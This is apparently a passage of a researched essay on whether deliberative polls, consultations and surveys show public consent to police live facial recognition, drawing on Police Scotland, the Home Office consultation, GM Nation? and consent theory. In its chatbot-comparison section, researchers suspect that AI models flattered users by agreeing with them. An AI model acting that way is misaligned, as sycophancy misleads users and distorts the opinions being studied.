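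The size of these groups limits what such a poll can detect. If about half of each group ended up supporting a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between deliberators and controls would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing how much each person changed can be more precise, because it removes differences that existed from the start. But 52 people are still too few to say much about those who were strongly opposed at the beginning, since even if one in ten were, that would be only about five people.

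A month later the same lab ran a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by making purchases. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

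This looks like a typical conditional objection. It is also easy to satisfy, because someone who dislikes AI agents can decline to use one, and the approval step gives each user a veto, while police cameras offer neither option. A company could reasonably use the result to guide product design, but it is weak evidence about how people respond to safeguards on a system they cannot avoid.

According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" A participant who thought companies should not build agents at all would have had trouble answering either. Academics and civil society groups had vetted the briefing for balance, but this did not help much because the questions assumed that agents would be used. The Citizens' Biometrics Council asked what "is or isn't OK", which at least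 left room for a refusal.

### What else could explain a change of mind

People may change their opinions during these events because they learn something, as organisers usually say, but there are other possible explanations, and each needs a different precaution.

| What might have changed the answers | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Answering the same questions twice, or news between the surveys | A control group that answers both surveys and does nothing else |
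| The organisers' choice of briefing, experts and questions | Several briefings, written by rival camps and assigned at random |
| Pressure from other participants | Private answers, a group that reads the briefing but has no discussion, and a further survey weeks later |
| Learning | Factual tests before and after, and a group that attends a similar event on another subject |

Control groups help show whether discussion caused a change in opinion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, with 6,342 participants in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023. The control groups saw no briefing and joined no discussion, yet their opinions had drawn closer together when they were surveyed a second time, because they had answered the questions before. Without a control group, organisers might have credited the discussion with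 that agreement.

The Norwegian poll passes this test, while Dibb and colleagues describe no comparable check for the summits. But a control group that stays at home cannot rule out framing. The effect measured in Norway combines the reading, the discussion and the expert session, so a slanted briefing would have raised support just as a fair one might. Organisers could test this by giving half the groups a police force's account of facial recognition and the other half a civil liberties group's. If both halves ended with the same level of support, the briefing probably did not decide the outcome.

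Social pressure was a particular risk at the SurPRISE summits. People voted anonymously, but the head facilitator put the room's results on a large screen after each question, so anyone in a minority of 10 per cent knew it before the next vote. People seem to care about this kind of exposure. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from fAIrgov, the project behind the Norwegian poll, summarises a Norwegian study which found that people were more willing to join a mini-public if they would not have to reveal their attitudes publicly.

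### Opinion mixing

Goyal and colleagues proposed a way to detect changes in opinion that averages don't show. Suppose everyone in a deliberative poll moves halfway towards the middle. Their opinions are now closer together, but the people are still in the same order, from most opposed to most supportive. Goyal and colleagues think this pattern fits conformity. If some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics, the order changes, which they take as a sign that people have really reconsidered. They call this reshuffling *opinion mixing*.

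They measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who was more supportive before is still the more supportive one afterwards:

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody changes places between the two rankings and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 (about 69 of 71) and 93 per cent in 2023 (about 41 of 44). So the discussions changed who agreed with whom, beyond the reshuffling that happens when people answer twice. But disagreement among deliberators grew on some issues and shrank on others. This complicates the more optimistic view in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* that well-organised discussion between people who differ appears to reduce polarisation.

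However, conformity can also produce mixing. Organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so by chance some groups lean towards AI and others against it. Suppose a woman who scores AI at 3 joins a group of enthusiasts, and a man who scores it at 4 joins a group of sceptics. If both drift towards their companions, she might end at 6 and he at 2, and they would have swapped places without reconsidering anything. Confusion would also change the order if tired people answer more carelessly at the end of a long event.

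Goyal and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in a third event, held in 2021 with 617 participants in 116 groups at American colleges. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts for how much support each expressed, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. Either persuasion or pressure could explain this, but the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications, which fits persuasion better.

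New information made no such difference. But everybody had read the same briefing, so whatever they learned from it would not show up as a difference between groups. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the view that deliberation works by teaching people facts. The event also had no control group, and good arguments were not randomly assigned to groups, so groups with better arguments may have differed in other ways.

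### Chatbots as a comparison

The chatbot study provides a check on the influence of peer pressure. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, and compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of talking to a chatbot. Deliberative polls lack this kind of comparison when their controls stay at home, and an enjoyable day as the organisers' paid guest might itself make people more agreeable.

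Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support in the policy conversations too. There was no such relationship among people who talked about travel. Since people in a chat have no fellow participants to please, peer pressure is probably not needed to explain which way opinion moves in a deliberative poll. The chats averaged only ten minutes, which suggests that hearing the arguments may explain a good part of the change in opinion.

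The one difference was that opinions became less spread out in the original polls but slightly more spread out after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models flattered users by agreeing with them. Talking with other people may also bring opinions closer together, whether through good arguments or a wish to get along.

A deliberative poll does not guarantee that a change of mind was legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues chose the method as their standard because they already thought it fair, and they concede that no process is free of bias, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing. A police force that wrote its own briefing and picked its own experts could not claim the standard's authority just because it asked people the same questions before and after deliberation. Even a well-founded change of mind among the participants would not amount to consent from the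 residents who were not there.

### What happens to strong opponents

The most useful result of a deliberative exercise for identifying fixed opposition would be a record of who said no at the start and who said no at the end. The figures from SurPRISE, the Citizens' Biometrics Council and the Norwegian poll are averages, shares and recommendations, which do not trace individual opponents.

Hewitt and colleagues divided people by their initial attitudes and found that chats and deliberative polls still moved opinion in similar directions within these groups. These group averages don't show how many opponents moved. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban also compare groups, using a deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in four countries. They divide people by demographic group, which would help a police force learn whether older people respond differently, but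 not whether opponents do.

Opinion mixing can't show whether the strongest opponents moved. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 score a police camera scheme at 0 out of 10 both before and after deliberation, while the other 90 always score it higher but change their order at random. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, the 900 that match one of the ten with one of the 90 keep their order. Among the remaining pairs, those that switch order and those that keep it cancel out. Tau is therefore about 0.18, which would suggest widespread changes of mind even though none of the ten strongest opponents moved.

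Measures of softening are more relevant but easy to misread. In the Meta polls, people with extreme views tended to move towards the middle, but Goyal and colleagues found that this tendency was only marginally stronger among deliberators than among controls. Part of the movement is a statistical effect, because some people who choose 0 are having an unusually negative day and will choose a higher number next time whatever happens in between. An organiser could mistake this for persuasion without a control group that includes strong opponents for comparison.

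Averages also hide why some people do not change their minds, and those reasons may be the most valuable thing such an event produces. These people still object after reading the briefing, hearing the experts and listening to their neighbours. Some may want a safeguard that nobody proposed, while others may distrust the briefing or object on principle. A force would need to respond differently to each objection, and the event would give it time to ask people in person why they object.

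Even then, it would cover only the opponents who attended. Most people decline invitations to these events, and a resident who thinks the decision has already been made may see no reason to spend a Saturday on one. If such opponents stay away more often than other people, a deliberative poll will make opposition look rarer and less firm than it is.

Organisers could report the rest without difficulty by publishing a grid of counts, with the seven possible first answers down the side and the seven final answers across the top, and a matching grid for the control group. The first row would show how many people started out very strongly opposed and where they finished. The Norwegian researchers surveyed the same people before and after the event, so they could fill in both grids from answers they already have.

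## Whose objections are counted: self-selected opponents and representative samples

People who distrust an institution may stay away from its deliberative events, but they are often the first to answer its open consultations. The Home Office's consultation on facial recognition had at least 17 questions. Someone who finds police cameras intolerable has a very good reason to spend an evening answering them unpaid, while someone who mildly favours the cameras has little reason to, especially as the police are getting the cameras anyway.

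A difference in motivation can change the result a great deal. Suppose 100,000 adults divide as the Home Office's representative survey did, with 64,000 in support, 11,000 opposed and 25,000 in neither group. If 5 per cent of the opponents reply to a consultation, along with 0.5 per cent of the supporters and 0.1 per cent of the rest, officials would receive 550 replies against the cameras, 320 in favour and 25 undecided. Opponents would then make up 61 per cent of replies without anyone lying or organising a campaign. The two sides would send equal numbers of replies if opponents were only about six times as likely to reply as supporters (64 ÷ 11). Officials can't infer the public's views from the replies because they don't know how likely each group was to reply.

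Surveys have the opposite weakness, since they collect answers from people who would never have volunteered one. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Live facial recognition exists, but some of the Home Office's 64 per cent presumably formed their view while reading the question. The survey gives their answers the same weight as those of people who have followed the subject for years. A survey showing two-thirds support and a consultation with mostly hostile replies can therefore both be accurate.

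### Being typical, caring and being affected

When opponents tell a police force to listen to them, they may be claiming that most people agree with them. Only a representative sample can test that claim, because even a thousand people who chose to write angry letters may not be typical of the public.

They may instead be claiming that they care more than other people do. A consultation picks this up fairly well, because a reply costs effort. For example, the response from Asress Gikay, an academic at Brunel University, ran to 24 pages. But effort also depends on spare time, confidence in writing and being paid to do it, so a long reply from a campaign group's legal officer isn't a good measure of how much its members care. (Whether caring more should earn anyone extra weight is a separate matter.)

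Or they may be claiming that the decision affects them more. Shaun Thompson, whom officers questioned after a false match near London Bridge, has such a claim, and would have it even if he were the only objector in London. A shopkeeper who passes a fixed camera every day has one too. People can be badly affected without caring much or without knowing, and a child whom the software confuses with another child will not write to the Home Office. Affected people can also disagree with each other, as Steve Johnson of Police Scotland implied when he mentioned people whose relatives might go missing.

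A national survey is a poor way to find the most affected people. If one adult in a thousand had been through a wrongful stop, a sample of 3,920 would contain about four of them. An open consultation might attract more, but it would mix them with people who have strong views but no such experience. An institution that wants to hear from those affected usually has to seek them out.

### Police Scotland

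Police Scotland tried to hear all three kinds of claim, and the answers differed. Futurescot reported the results from the Edinburgh conference where the force first presented them.

| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open survey | Police use of live facial recognition in general | 49% comfortable, 48% uncomfortable |
| Open survey | Use in the night-time economy, where the risk of violence or sexual offending is high | 60% comfortable |
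| Open survey | Use to find vulnerable or missing people, for example at transport hubs | 59% comfortable |
| Open survey | Use at indoor events that terrorists might target or that some offenders may not attend | 60% comfortable |
| Open survey | Written comments | Mainly that the police should not use it |
| Earlier independent survey | Police Scotland's use in general, then in specific cases | 66% in support, then 72% |

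Gordon McCreadie, the officer who warned that the open survey was not representative, called it a "toe in the water". He also reported that 30 per cent of respondents would feel more comfortable if the police used the technology in specific circumstances. That figure may overstate how many people had conditional objections, because the share who were comfortable rose by only about 11 percentage points in the scenarios. If nobody went from comfortable to uncomfortable, about 11 per cent of respondents became comfortable. The other 19 of the 30 per cent were either already comfortable or still uncomfortable, but less so.

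The hostile comments don't contradict the 60 per cent. Respondents chose to take part, and some then chose to comment, so the commenters are self-selected twice. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 60 are comfortable with a scenario and 40 are not, and that 5 of the first group and 20 of the second write a comment. Four fifths of the comments will be hostile. Officials would be wrong to treat those comments as a vote, or to ignore them, because respondents could use the comment box to reject the whole idea and give a reason, while in the three scenarios they could only say how they felt about a use somebody else had chosen.

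The force also ran focus groups, which stressed the need for continued engagement with marginalised communities. These groups come closest to being able to say they are affected, and reporting a percentage would not meet their request for continued engagement.

McCreadie said that the force would have to hold a formal consultation with a representative sample before making any operational decision. Johnson, an assistant chief constable, hoped to start one fairly soon. He doubted that there would ever be "a true consensus" and said openly that he hoped the force would be allowed to use the technology with the right checks. The officers were also fairly candid about their evidence.

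*Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the force signalled it would press ahead with work on live facial recognition, focusing on three potential uses, including the night-time economy and finding missing people. Those scenarios came from the open survey, whose respondents were more comfortable with them than with the technology in general. The choice could be a sensible response to conditional objections, but a force that wanted to begin with the uses that are hardest to oppose would do the same.

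A year later Police Scotland had still not used the technology. In *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, O'Sullivan (September 2026) reported that Brian Plastow, Scotland's police biometrics commissioner, wanted an act of parliament before the force used it. Plastow thinks the force should have access to the technology, but he calls it "mass public surveillance" and argues that legislation is the best way to secure public acceptance and legitimacy. Scottish ministers regard any deployment as an operational matter for the police. William Webster, Plastow's counterpart for England and Wales, told O'Sullivan that nothing stops the force from buying and using the equipment, although it would presumably have to go through the Scottish Police Authority's process for assessing effects on rights. Without legislation, he said, the force itself would decide what counts as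 necessary and proportionate.

### The Home Office's consultation

In England and Wales, the Home Office asked for views on a new legal framework between 4 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. It promised a response within 12 weeks but published one on 4 November, almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that officials recorded 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. Even if nobody replied twice, fewer than one in 20,000 adults in England and Wales responded.

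The organisations that replied disagreed a good deal. Privacy International, a campaign group, wanted the law to prohibit uses including live facial recognition, handheld scanning by officers and any use of facial recognition at protests. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, supported responsible police use with effective safeguards. Gikay (2026) criticised the campaigners' proposals for blanket bans and moratoriums. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the rules to cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local councils and the tax authority.

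Campaigners can also help individuals to reply. Liberty published an explanation of the consultation's questions and its own positions. If many people copy a campaign's text, officials have to decide how to count the copies. In 2012 the Department of Health consulted on standardised tobacco packaging. The department counted about 666,000 campaign responses in its summary, 64 per cent of them against the idea. A small majority of the 2,444 detailed responses were in favour, so a minister could have quoted either result.

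Officials can count campaign replies separately or merge them into one, and neither method is obviously right. Separate counting favours the campaign with the best mailing list, while merging ignores the thousands of people who agreed with a text but did not write it. A copied letter adds no new reason, but it does show that somebody cared enough to send it, and the people who send copied letters may be those with the least time or confidence to write their own. The Home Office's total of 1,849 replies is too small for a campaign to have flooded this consultation as campaigners flooded the one on tobacco. Because officials did not treat the replies as a sample, the number of similar ones should also have mattered less than the arguments in them.

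But the government did not separate the two kinds of evidence when it described the results. The Home Office said the consultation had highlighted "strong support for its use" and a need for stronger safeguards. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said that citizens "by and large" supported the technology, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The survey of 3,920 people can support both statements about the public, but the unrepresentative consultation replies cannot establish either. The Home Office already had that survey when it opened the consultation, and its *Options assessment*, prepared for the launch, cited the finding that two in three people were in favour.

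In its more careful formal response, the Home Office said that the consultation and its other engagement had shown public support for a specific legal framework, and acknowledged differing views about what the framework should contain. That is probably true, but people can support a framework without supporting the cameras. A person who thinks the police should never scan a crowd and a chief constable who wants clearer powers to do so can both tick "yes" to new legislation. Big Brother Watch, one of the technology's leading opponents, also argues in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that a legal framework is needed, and Privacy International wanted one that banned live facial recognition.

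### What changed and what did not

The clearest change was to the scope of the law. The Home Office had framed the consultation around law enforcement. In *Two cameras, two rules*, a summary of one academic's reply, Page called that framing narrow and asked for consistent standards for police and private users.

| What respondents asked for | What the Home Office proposed or did |
|---|---|
| JUSTICE: cover all public bodies engaged in law enforcement | A framework for law enforcement "and other public bodies" |
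| Page: consistent standards for private users | A separate statutory code for businesses, consistent with the police rules |
| Webster: an oversight body that can audit, inspect and enforce | A new body with powers to monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, seek an injunction |
| Statewatch: at the very least, halt the rollout until better protections exist | An £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans |
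| Privacy International: prohibit live facial recognition | Police may use it if the use is intelligence-led and proportionate |

Other people inside and outside government may have wanted the same changes, so the table cannot show that a particular reply caused any of them. Still, it is fairly clear that the Home Office moved towards people who wanted more or wider rules, but not towards those who wanted the police to stop.

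Big Brother Watch had expected this. When the consultation opened, its director, Silkie Carlo, said that a government that took it seriously would halt police use until the outcome, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Ministers could reply that a pause would have led to fewer arrests, and that consulting on rules for a lawful practice does not require suspending it. But officials would have found it much easier to propose a ban in November if they had not spent the year paying for more vans.

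In the announcement, the Home Office justified going ahead mainly by citing the technology's benefits. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching, and the department cited arrests in Croydon and checks on sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival. These are good answers to someone who doubts that the cameras work, but not to someone who objects to checking people who aren't suspected of anything.

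One concession does bear on that objection. The new law is to let police use the cameras only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. How much this restricts the police will depend on how courts and the regulator interpret "could". With about 15,000 people on a London watchlist, an officer could sincerely believe that one of them might be on almost any busy street.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the new body will absorb, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supports lawful police use of the technology, but wrote that live facial recognition conflicts directly with the rights to privacy, free expression, free movement and peaceful assembly, and that legislation was essential to mitigate the risks. He listed seven matters on which the response lacked detail,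 including what the tests of necessity and proportionality will look like, who will decide whether a particular application is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. He had also watched recent deployments and found that practice differed between forces.

These gaps matter for anyone whose objection is conditional. A resident who would accept the cameras under a strong regulator can't yet tell whether she will get one, so it is too early to count her as satisfied. Her position is much like that of the Citizens' Biometrics Council members, who welcomed the ICO's guidance but doubted that anyone would enforce it.

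On the day of the announcement, TechRadar reported that privacy groups called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". A regulator can limit where the police use them, but the cameras will still scan everyone who passes. Sixteen days later, the dispute had moved to another device. The Metropolitan Police announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on London's streets, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that this permitted intrusive scans "without their consent". Privacy International had asked the Home Office to prohibit that use too.

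### What English law requires of a consultation

English law has no general duty to consult the public. A duty can come from a statute, a promise or an established practice, and a public body that chooses to consult without any duty must still do it properly. The standard comes from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. Under the Gunning principles:

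1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to allow people to consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time for them to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014 in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council*. Central government had replaced a national benefit that helped poorer households pay council tax, and had cut the funding. Haringey consulted on a scheme that would pass the cut on to claimants. It could instead have raised council tax, drawn on its reserves or spent less on services, but its consultation implied that there was no alternative. The court ruled this unlawful because people could not respond intelligently without knowing what the alternatives were and why the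 council had rejected them. By then the scheme had been running for well over a year, and the judges did not order Haringey to consult again, so winning such a case may change nothing for the people who brought it.

The judges in *Moseley* did not say that every consultation must discuss every option, and a public body has a good deal of freedom to choose its subject. The ruling may therefore not help people who want no cameras at all, even though "do not use this" is an alternative to every set of rules. The Home Office could argue that it was consulting about a legal framework, which was still at a formative stage, and not about whether police should use a technology they already had. An opponent would answer that the framework assumes police will use the technology. A court's decision might depend on what ministers had promised. In 2007 the High Court ruled against the government over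 nuclear power stations because ministers had promised the fullest public consultation before changing policy and had then issued a paper that read like an early look at the issues.

The fourth principle bears most directly on fixed opposition. Officials may read an argument for a ban, understand it and reject it, and they need not count the replies as votes. But they may not ignore an argument because the person making it was always going to make it. The law is therefore much stricter about whether officials consider an objection than about how much weight they then give it.

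The principles are also meant to ensure fairness to the people who respond, not to measure public opinion accurately, so a consultation could satisfy all four even if only campaigners replied. They bind public bodies, so a supermarket can usually install facial recognition without holding a consultation.

### GM Nation? and its closed groups

In the summer of 2003 the UK government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate about growing genetically modified crops. An independent steering board ran it. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and just over half of them said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

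The organisers expected critics to say these were activists, so they also held closed groups that nobody could volunteer for. Recruiters picked 77 people from varied backgrounds and kept out anyone already active on the subject. The ten groups met, spent two weeks learning about GM crops and keeping diaries, and met again.

The people in the closed groups began with much less settled opinions than people at the open meetings. By the second meeting they were more willing to accept some benefits, especially for medicine and developing countries, but more worried about the risks. The steering board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject, and that the wider public did not hold fundamentally different values from the people at the open meetings. If that is right, the views of self-selected opponents may be roughly what other people's would become with more information,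 and officials should not dismiss those opponents as a strange minority.

Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, were not convinced that the open meetings gave a fair picture of public opinion. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005) reports their survey of 1,363 people soon after the debate ended, in which 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The debate had correctly shown that opponents outnumbered supporters, which they did by nearly three to one in the survey. But it had made outright opposition look much more common than it was, and had largely missed how many people were ambivalent.

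The closed groups could not have settled the matter. They had only 77 members, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points. There was no control group, and newspapers ran many stories about GM food that summer. The members also did their own research, so they may well have read the same campaign material as the activists. Engagement does not always harden people's views, since the Norwegians who deliberated about AI in public services became more supportive.

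Still, the organisers were right to collect separate evidence on whether the 37,000 were typical, instead of assuming that they were typical or that they were cranks. A police force could do the same fairly cheaply by also putting its consultation questions to a random sample. It would then know how far the two sets of answers differ, and could read the consultation responses for their arguments without worrying about the percentages.

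In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and said they would judge other crops case by case. This offered something to people who were worried about particular risks and nothing to those who had said "never". (The manufacturer soon withdrew the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic.)

### Recruiting by prior attitude

A mini-public can make sure that it includes opponents by selecting members partly by their views. Organisers ask everyone who accepts the invitation what they think about the subject, then choose members so that the proportions holding each view match those in a national survey. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned in 2019, did this with people's level of concern about climate change. The 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit used people's referendum votes, and had 25 members who had voted to leave, 22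 who had voted to remain and three who had not voted.

Matching by age, sex and region does not do the same job. Suppose 4 per cent of adults strongly oppose police facial recognition, as the Home Office's survey found, and a force draws 50 people at random. The chance that none of them is a strong opponent is:

0.96^50 ≈ 13%

This assumes that strong opponents accept the invitation as readily as other people. If they were half as likely to accept, they would make up about 2 per cent of those who accepted, and the chance that the panel would include none would rise to about 36 per cent. The force could then report truthfully that a representative panel had heard the evidence and that nobody strongly objected.

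A quota would fix this, but proportional representation still leaves strong opponents with two seats out of 50. That is fair if the panel will vote, but two people are far too few to show why people object and whether anything would satisfy them. For that purpose, the force would do better to recruit 15 opponents and not treat their votes as typical. Opponents might reasonably suspect a trick in either case, so the organisers should publish the quotas before they start.

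The screening question is another weak point. People asked how they voted in a referendum can report something they did, but people asked about facial recognition may form an opinion on the spot. The question usually measures how strongly people object, not how fixed their view is, so a panel with the right number of strong opponents may still include no one who thinks the practice is wrong. People who badly want a seat may also adjust their answers once they know that the organisers are short of sceptics.

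### When AI runs the engagement

Some organisers now want AI to summarise arguments, moderate discussions or check facts, which would let many more people take part. When the subject is AI, using it in these ways could put off the people whose objections organisers need to hear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested the idea in Germany in February 2025 on an online panel of 1,850 adults, with quotas for age, gender, region and education.

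Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wrote descriptions of 12 jobs in a deliberative exercise, such as choosing a balanced group of participants, translating, or spotting disruptive behaviour. Each respondent read six of them, chosen at random. In three, a human would do the job, and in the other three an AI system would, also assigned at random. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part in such a session and whether they agreed with five statements about its quality, including "I trust this process".

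On average, people were less interested in taking part when AI did the job, and they expected a worse discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and smaller among those who saw greater benefits or tended to attribute human qualities to it.

A police force that used an AI moderator for a discussion of its cameras might therefore lose more people who are wary of AI than people who are enthusiastic about it. Its usual checks might not reveal the loss, because the divide between these groups did not follow the usual divides in education and social background. The participants could match the census on every measure and still be unusually relaxed about AI.

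The experiment measured what people said they would do, and many who say they are interested in a public meeting never go to one. Each person also read about both human and AI facilitators, which may have drawn attention to the difference and made the penalty look larger than it would be for someone who received a single invitation. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about people who see AI as risky may explain why they were more reluctant. An organiser could test whether an AI moderator keeps sceptics away by sending out two versions of an invitation, only one of which mentions the moderator, and comparing who accepts each version and who then turns up. The reply form would include a short question about AI to identify the sceptics.

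## When a public can be said to consent, and whether consent can be presumed

A police force that recruits its respondents carefully can learn, at most, how many people want the cameras and how many don't. It would still need a reason why some residents' agreement should allow it to scan others who refused or were never asked. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, usually with governments in mind. They disagree about whether people must actually agree, or whether it is enough that they would agree or that they ought to.

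### Consent by staying

On the simplest account, nobody has authority over a person unless that person has agreed to it. Hardly anyone has ever agreed, which Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent". In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke tried to solve this problem by counting behaviour as agreement. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives *tacit consent* to its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. Owning land is enough, and so is a week's lodging or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

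By Locke's reasoning, anyone who walks down a street in Bath consents only to obey the law while she is there. That might oblige her to leave the camera van alone, but it doesn't show that she agreed to the police scanning her face, since she would have given the same consent by walking down the street if the law had banned the cameras.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, objected that remaining in a country does not amount to consent. Consent is a deliberate act, and most people who use a road have no thought of consenting to anything. They may still have an obligation in return for the roads and police protection, but it would come from fairness or gratitude. Simmons thought Locke had mistaken that obligation for consent.

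Silence can sometimes be consent. If a company chairman proposes a new time for a meeting, asks for objections and hears none, the board has agreed. For Simmons, silence counts as consent only if people know that they face a choice and know when the period for objecting ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have extremely bad consequences, so the board's silence would not count if the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow.

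A camera van meets the last two conditions better than a government does. Philosophers who think residents consent by staying have to say that residents could emigrate, and Simmons replied that most people would have to leave home, family and friends behind. Someone who reads the police sign in time only has to take another street, although if the force puts permanent cameras across the whole town centre and she works there, she could lose her job by avoiding them. But the sign doesn't meet the condition that people must know they face a choice about consenting, because the police use it to tell people that their faces are being scanned and don't ask them anything.

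Walking past the sign does not count as consent even under a looser definition. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor may go in to enjoy the park, with no intention of taking on an obligation. Raz, a legal philosopher, therefore defined consent by what people believe they are doing. They must believe that their behaviour will change what somebody else may or must do, that it will do so because they believe this, and that onlookers will understand it that way. A woman who walks past the cameras has no such beliefs, because as far as she knows, the police would scan her even if she told them she refused.

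Some philosophers have defended more careful versions of tacit consent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) interprets it as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent and does not rely on residence. Either version might let a police force presume consent from the many residents who never reply, but not from objectors, because a letter saying "I do not agree to this" clearly rebuts the presumption.

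Simmons also distinguished consent, an act that changes what other people may do, from approval, which is an attitude. A homeowner can think well of a builder without hiring him. The Home Office's figure of 64 per cent support for police facial recognition measures approval rather than consent, and this would be true even if support were 100 per cent.

### What people would agree to

Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) explains that these people simply try to get as many "primary goods" as they can, such as liberties and income, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people know who they are, and each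 asks whether a proposal is acceptable given her own reasons, without pressing those reasons unreasonably.

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, a resident would not know whether she was the mother of a missing child or Shaun Thompson, the man officers questioned after a false match. She might accept the cameras if the watchlist were short and people stopped by mistake had a good remedy. But Rawls gave basic liberties priority over other goods, so she might also refuse. He designed the veil for choosing the basic rules of a society, and it gives no clear answer about whether police should use a camera van.

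Scanlon's test is more useful here because it compares complaints one person at a time. To answer Thompson, the police would have to show that somebody would have a stronger complaint without the cameras than he has with them, perhaps a woman whose attacker would walk past officers unnoticed. Adding up the small benefits to everyone else in London would not be enough. A force could learn a good deal about how to design its policy by trying to meet this test.

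But neither test shows that anyone has consented. A woman who hates the idea of the police scanning her would not know behind the veil that she hates it. If she would accept the cameras there, that may show that the scheme is fair to people in her position. The police could then reasonably argue that the cameras are justified, but not that she agreed to them.

Doctors use a more personal kind of hypothetical consent. When a patient is unconscious, they ask what she would have wanted, given her beliefs and values. Her actual views determine the answer, so this approach respects her will in a way that the veil does not. But doctors use it only because the patient cannot answer for herself, whereas a resident who has just ticked "oppose" can.

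### When refusing is wrong

Estlund's own theory offers more to someone who wants to override a refusal. He noticed that philosophers think consent creates authority only if it meets certain standards, for example that the person was informed and nobody forced them, but that a refusal blocks authority whatever its flaws. He asked why flaws could not invalidate a refusal too.

In Estlund's main example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse. If her authority over him depended on his consent, he could escape the duty to obey by behaving badly. Estlund thinks Joe's refusal has no effect, and she has authority over him just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*.

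Someone might argue in the same way that residents ought to help the police find missing children, so refusing the cameras is wrong and the refusal has no effect. But they would first have to show that refusing is wrong, and a person who thinks the police have no right to check people they do not suspect has a respectable reason to refuse. The theory is even less help against the woman who thinks the police keep a record of every face, because she is mistaken, not acting wrongly.

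Estlund's argument also concerns authority, which he defines as the power to create a duty to obey, rather than the permission the police need to scan passers-by. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes authority from legitimacy, which is about whether the state may issue and enforce its commands at all. Police who scan passers-by with cameras are not commanding them to do anything, and Estlund says that disregarding a refusal of authority gives nobody permission to act.

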